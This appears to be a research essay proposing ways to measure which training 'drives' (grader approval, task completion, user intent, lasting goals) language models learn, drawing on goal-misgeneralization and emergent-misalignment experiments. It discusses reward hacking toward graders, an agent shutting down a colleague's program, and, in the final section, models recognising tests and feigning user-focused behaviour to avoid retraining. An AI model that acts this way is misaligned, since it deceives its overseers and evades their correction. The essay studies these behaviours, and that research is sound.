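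A network can also learn a mixture of two goals. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples while monsters chased it, and let it pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept favouring shields after the monsters had gone, but it also collected some apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. Tests of the four drives should therefore allow for networks that have a mixture of drives.

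An apparent preference for one goal may depend on a detail of the input. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this preference by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

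The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent mostly learned to find the line using one of these two channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. An agent that relied on the green channel could later choose the green line and seem to care about shape. Similarly, a coding agent that seems to prefer the grader to the user might only prefer whatever comes last in the prompt.

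### Comparing a narrow habit with a general one

Experiments on bad advice come closer to measuring the representational cost of a general tendency in a language model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model misbehave far outside the subject of those examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and the insecure-code experiments of Betley and others are one case. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, cites a survey in which experts had not expected it.

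In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why a model becomes generally harmful when a narrow change would fit the data. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

The researchers found it difficult to produce a model that was bad only at medicine. They first mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

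They succeeded by penalising changes outside medicine. Their training minimised

loss on bad medical advice + μ · D,

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for each next word had moved from those of the original chat model. They calculated D on questions about other subjects, and μ set the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

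The researchers could now compare a narrow solution with a general one. They did this for three kinds of small update to one layer of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two were low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix W frozen and add the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, that means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The experiments used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32.

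To compare efficiency, the researchers scaled each finished update to a range of norms without changing its direction, and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. That loss was still higher than the general solutions' lowest loss, so the general solutions fit the medical examples better with a smaller change.

To compare stability, they replaced each update x with

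x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, then x′ is too, so the noise changes the direction of the update but not its size. With ε = 0.6, for example, x′ keeps 0.8 of the original update. At every level of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

When the researchers also started from the narrow solution and continued training without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned again. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrowly misaligned, which they don't find surprising because the penalty pushes strongly against the general solution. The first result is more informative because the narrow solution already fit the training data fairly well, and nothing in that data required harmful answers on other subjects.

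These measurements support the estimate that a drive takes more to represent when it includes a condition. The narrow solution has to represent both the tendency to give bad advice and when to give it. A patchwork, or a general planner that satisfies the grader in coding tasks and the user in conversation, also needs such conditions. But grader approval, task completion, user intent and outcome pursuit can all be equally general, so the experiment gives no reason to favour one over another.

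The result also depends on the measure. By KL divergence, the general solution was about twice as far from the original chat model as the narrow one, even on medical questions. A small change to the weights had produced a large change in behaviour. Training that favours small weight changes would therefore favour the general solution, but training that penalises changes in behaviour might not. Some reinforcement learning uses such a penalty, including the runs in which Morris and colleagues trained models on harder mathematics.

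### Why the general solution fits better

A general tendency might take fewer bits than a conditional one, but this doesn't obviously explain why it also has a lower loss on medical questions, where both give bad advice. In the discussion of *Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question and gives good advice. The loss would then be very high, because the model assigns a very low probability to the bad answer in the training data.

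Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. The narrow model gives it 0.6 when it recognises the question and 0.001 when it doesn't. If it fails to recognise 5% of questions, its average loss is

0.95 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 1.2 bits.

The narrow model has the higher loss even though it gives the training answer a higher probability on average, about 0.57 compared with 0.5.

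One reader doubts this explanation because language models should easily recognise medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. The researcher presents the explanation as an intuition that the team has yet to test. If it is correct, the general solution's advantage could be smaller in reinforcement learning. If each answer of the rewarded kind earned one point, the narrow model in this example would average 0.57 points and the general model 0.5. A rare failure would lose the narrow model only one point, so the fine-tuning result may not carry over to a drive that develops through reward.

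Another reader notes that the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the bad advice under a system prompt that asked for subtle misalignment. Learning to behave as that short prompt requests may be easier than learning to do so only in medicine. This reader has also found that changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password. However, personalities can include conditions, as with the reader's example of a model that cheats on hard problems and behaves well on easy ones.

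The number of different examples also matters. When the researchers trained a rank-1 adapter repeatedly on about four examples, it could learn the narrow behaviour without the penalty, but with five it sometimes became generally misaligned. A rank-32 adapter could remain narrow with 15 to 25 examples. This is roughly what one would expect if an adapter memorises examples when there are few and learns a rule when there are too many to store. The evidence is weak, though, because these models gave bad medical advice much less often and in some cases gave all their misaligned responses in Mandarin.

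### How small an update can be

The smallest adapter that produces a behaviour f gives an upper limit on its conditional description length:

K(f | w₀) ≤ bits in the adapter + bits that describe how to apply it.

The second term is nearly the same for every behaviour if the method stays fixed. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These adapters are small compared with the model's 14 billion weights, but they still contain many thousands of numbers, far more than any of the pointers in the worked example should need.

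TinyLoRA, the method Morris and colleagues used for mathematics, can train far fewer numbers. It finds the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, combines them in fixed random ways, and trains only the amount of each combination. Many matrices can share the same amounts, so a single number can alter the whole network. Training one number improved a Qwen model's accuracy on mathematical word problems by about 4%. That number takes up 16 bits, about the same as one of the estimated pointers.

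The type of training has a large effect on accuracy. With 13 trained numbers, training on worked solutions raised accuracy to only 83%, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. With 120 numbers, the figures were 84% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that nothing in a worked solution separates the features that matter from incidental details, so the model has to learn both. In reinforcement learning, features that don't affect success tend to average out over many attempts. A drive could therefore seem to need more trained numbers when an adapter is trained on written examples than it would in reinforcement learning, because some of the adapter's capacity goes to the style of the examples.

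Ordinary adapters are too large to reveal such differences, because an adapter with spare capacity can learn a drive that needs few bits and one that needs many equally well. Thinking Machines trained models on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run provides about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for the Llama model in the experiment has about 3 million weights.

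The choice of model could also affect the result. Thinking Machines used Llama for these runs because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Morris and colleagues' Llama model barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, while the Qwen model gained about five percentage points with only one. Drives would present the same problem, since a model already trained on many examples of user-focused behaviour may need only a tiny update to produce it.

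### Measuring how easily a network's concepts can be read

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether the user would object to an action. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not how accessible it is. A powerful probe might compute the answer from separate pieces of information that the network itself never combines.

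Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, address this by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. Their measure reflects both how well the probe does and how much effort it needs to do so. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes two standard ways to calculate such a length. The variational method adds the probe's errors to a penalty for the complexity of its weights. The prequential method avoids a separate penalty by having the probe predict each label before training on it:

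L = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th set of activations, yᵢ is its label, and pᵢ₋₁ is the probe's prediction after it has trained on the earlier examples.

Suppose a probe is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no labels about what users want. If it needs 50 examples to learn the concept, the first 50 labels take about 1 bit each to encode. If the other 950 take 0.1 bits each, the total is 145 bits. Suppose a second probe is trained on 1,000 labels about the grader's score. If it needs 500 examples to learn and the other 500 take 0.1 bits each, the total is 550 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but what users want is much easier to read from the activations than the grader's score.

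Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, extend this idea to fine-tuning. They subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

excess description length = L − n · (final loss per new label).

With a final loss of 0.1 bits, the excess is 45 bits for the user's wishes and 450 for the grader's score. The rest is uncertainty that training didn't remove. Researchers can calculate the excess from training records and a set of new examples, without knowing the shortest possible program.

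Excess description length counts only information that helps with new examples. If labels are random, the trained model does no better on new examples than the original model, so the excess is close to zero. The 808-bit list of unrelated exceptions in the worked example would add almost nothing to the excess, because memorising it wouldn't help with new episodes. The measure is better suited to pointers and general rules. It also depends on the training algorithm, so a poor choice of settings could make a drive that needs few bits seem to need many.

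A related method could test which concept best explains a network's choices. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) treats a capability f as helpful for some data if it shortens the description of the labels y given the inputs x:

L(y | x, f) < L(y | x).

The labels could be the actions that a coding agent chose, and f could supply either the grader's score for each possible action or the user's opinion of it. If knowing the scores saved 300 bits and knowing the user's opinions saved 50, the agent's behaviour would seem to fit grader approval better than user intent. This comparison works only on tasks where the scores and the opinions differ.

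### A proposed test of the four drives

No published experiment seems to have compared all four drives with these measures, so the following test is a proposal. It starts with tasks in which each drive favours a different action. For example, suppose a shop's website is down and the agent has time for only one action. Its instructions are to turn the status page green. Earlier messages show that the user wants the shop to reopen without disrupting anybody else's work. According to a note on grading, a long incident report will get full marks.

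| Drive | Action it favours |
|---|---|
| Grader approval | Write the long report |
| Task completion | Turn the status page green |
| User intent | Repair the site without disturbing other programs, with a 90% chance that it stays online |
| Outcome pursuit, assigned form | Repair the site by shutting down a colleague's program, with a 99% chance that it stays online |
| Outcome pursuit, lasting form | Install a particular map library, if the lasting goal is for more websites to use it |

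Researchers would write many tasks with this structure, covering different kinds of work, and set some aside for testing. The model would answer each task with one letter, and the order of the options would vary so that no drive had an easier answer to produce. The researchers would then train one adapter for each row of the table. The adapters would be the same size and train on the same tasks, but each would be rewarded for a different action.

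The row for the lasting form would measure only part of its representational cost, because rewarding a model for installing the library teaches it the goal without requiring it to reason about why a high score helps. To include that reasoning, researchers would need tasks in which the model has to score well now to be able to install the library later.

Testing each drive would require adapters of several sizes, from one trained number up to rank 1. The smallest adapter that reaches, say, 90% on the test tasks gives a rough upper limit in bits. The noise test and the comparison of loss against norm would follow the method of Soligo, Turner and colleagues. Excess description length could be used to estimate the amount of data, with a separate set of adapters trained on the correct letters instead of reward.

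It is also necessary to measure what the model does before training, as the CoinRun baseline did for coins the agent reached only in passing. With five options, random choice would select each one 20% of the time. If the model already chose the user-intent action 60% of the time before training, the user-intent adapter would have less to learn than the others.

Transfer to new graders would show whether an adapter had learned a drive or a habit. Researchers could train with unit tests and reward models, then test with human raters whose standards appear only in the prompt. One measure is

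transfer = gain with new graders / gain with familiar graders.

If an adapter raises its action's share from 20% to 90% with familiar graders and from 20% to 76% with new ones, the gains are 70 and 56 percentage points, so the transfer is 56/70, or 0.8. A drive that takes few bits but transfers poorly is probably a habit that happened to fit the training tasks.

The most important step would be to test whether representational cost predicts which drives a model learns. Researchers would train fresh copies of the model on ambiguous tasks, where all the drives favour the same action, then test each copy on tasks where the drives favour different actions to see which drive it had learned. If models are more likely to learn drives with lower representational cost, the drives with the lowest measured cost should appear most often, after allowing for how common each was before training. Researchers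 could also continue training each finished adapter on the ambiguous tasks. If adapters for user intent often drifted towards grader approval and the reverse rarely happened, that would be good evidence of a bias towards grader approval, much like the return to general misalignment.

Every comparison needs many random seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their seeds, and just one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. With 20 runs for each drive, researchers would have only about a 4% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 500 runs. Twenty runs could still reveal a large difference in average representational cost, and they would take fairly little compute with very small adapters.

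The test also needs several families of base model. The tenfold gap in update size between Llama and Qwen could easily exceed the difference between two drives, so researchers should compare drives within each model and check whether their order holds across models. If user intent needs the smallest update in one family and grader approval does in another, the difference probably comes from the models' training data rather than from anything inherent in the drives.

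### How the results could mislead

A network may represent something clearly without acting on it. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through that wall. If the actor had been seeking the positions the critic valued, it would have stopped there or come back, but it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. Similarly, a probe might find a clear representation of the grader's score in a network that doesn't act on it. To find out, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether the network's behavior changed with it.

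An adapter may also bring out a habit the model already has. Donoway and colleagues distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching a new one, and note that two models can perform identically before fine-tuning even though only one has the capability in latent form. If assistant training has already taught a model to serve users, a few examples may be enough for a user-intent adapter. That would be a correct measurement for that model, but it wouldn't show that so few examples would have been enough before assistant training. Running the test on both the pretrained model and the finished assistant would help show how much assistant training contributed.

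The wording of the tasks could make one drive stand out. If every grading note contains the word "score", the adapter for grader approval might just learn to detect that word. Different people should write versions of each task, and the notes about the grader and the user should swap places. If the measured cost of a drive varies by 50 bits between wordings, a 6-bit difference between drives could be due to wording alone.

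A drive may also seem absent when training has only suppressed it. When Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a weaker penalty on changes outside medicine, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the researchers scaled up the finished updates, general misalignment appeared. Scaling up an adapter for user intent could similarly show whether it also contains a weaker drive towards grader approval.

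Finally, a capable model may recognise the tasks as a test. A model driven by grader approval might guess that safety researchers are watching and do what the user wants because it expects the researchers to approve. A model with a lasting goal might do the same to avoid retraining. Both would appear to be driven by user intent, especially on tasks that don't mention a grader. Tasks from ordinary use would be harder to recognise as a test, but the drives rarely lead to such clearly different choices on them, and researchers often couldn't be sure what the user had wanted.
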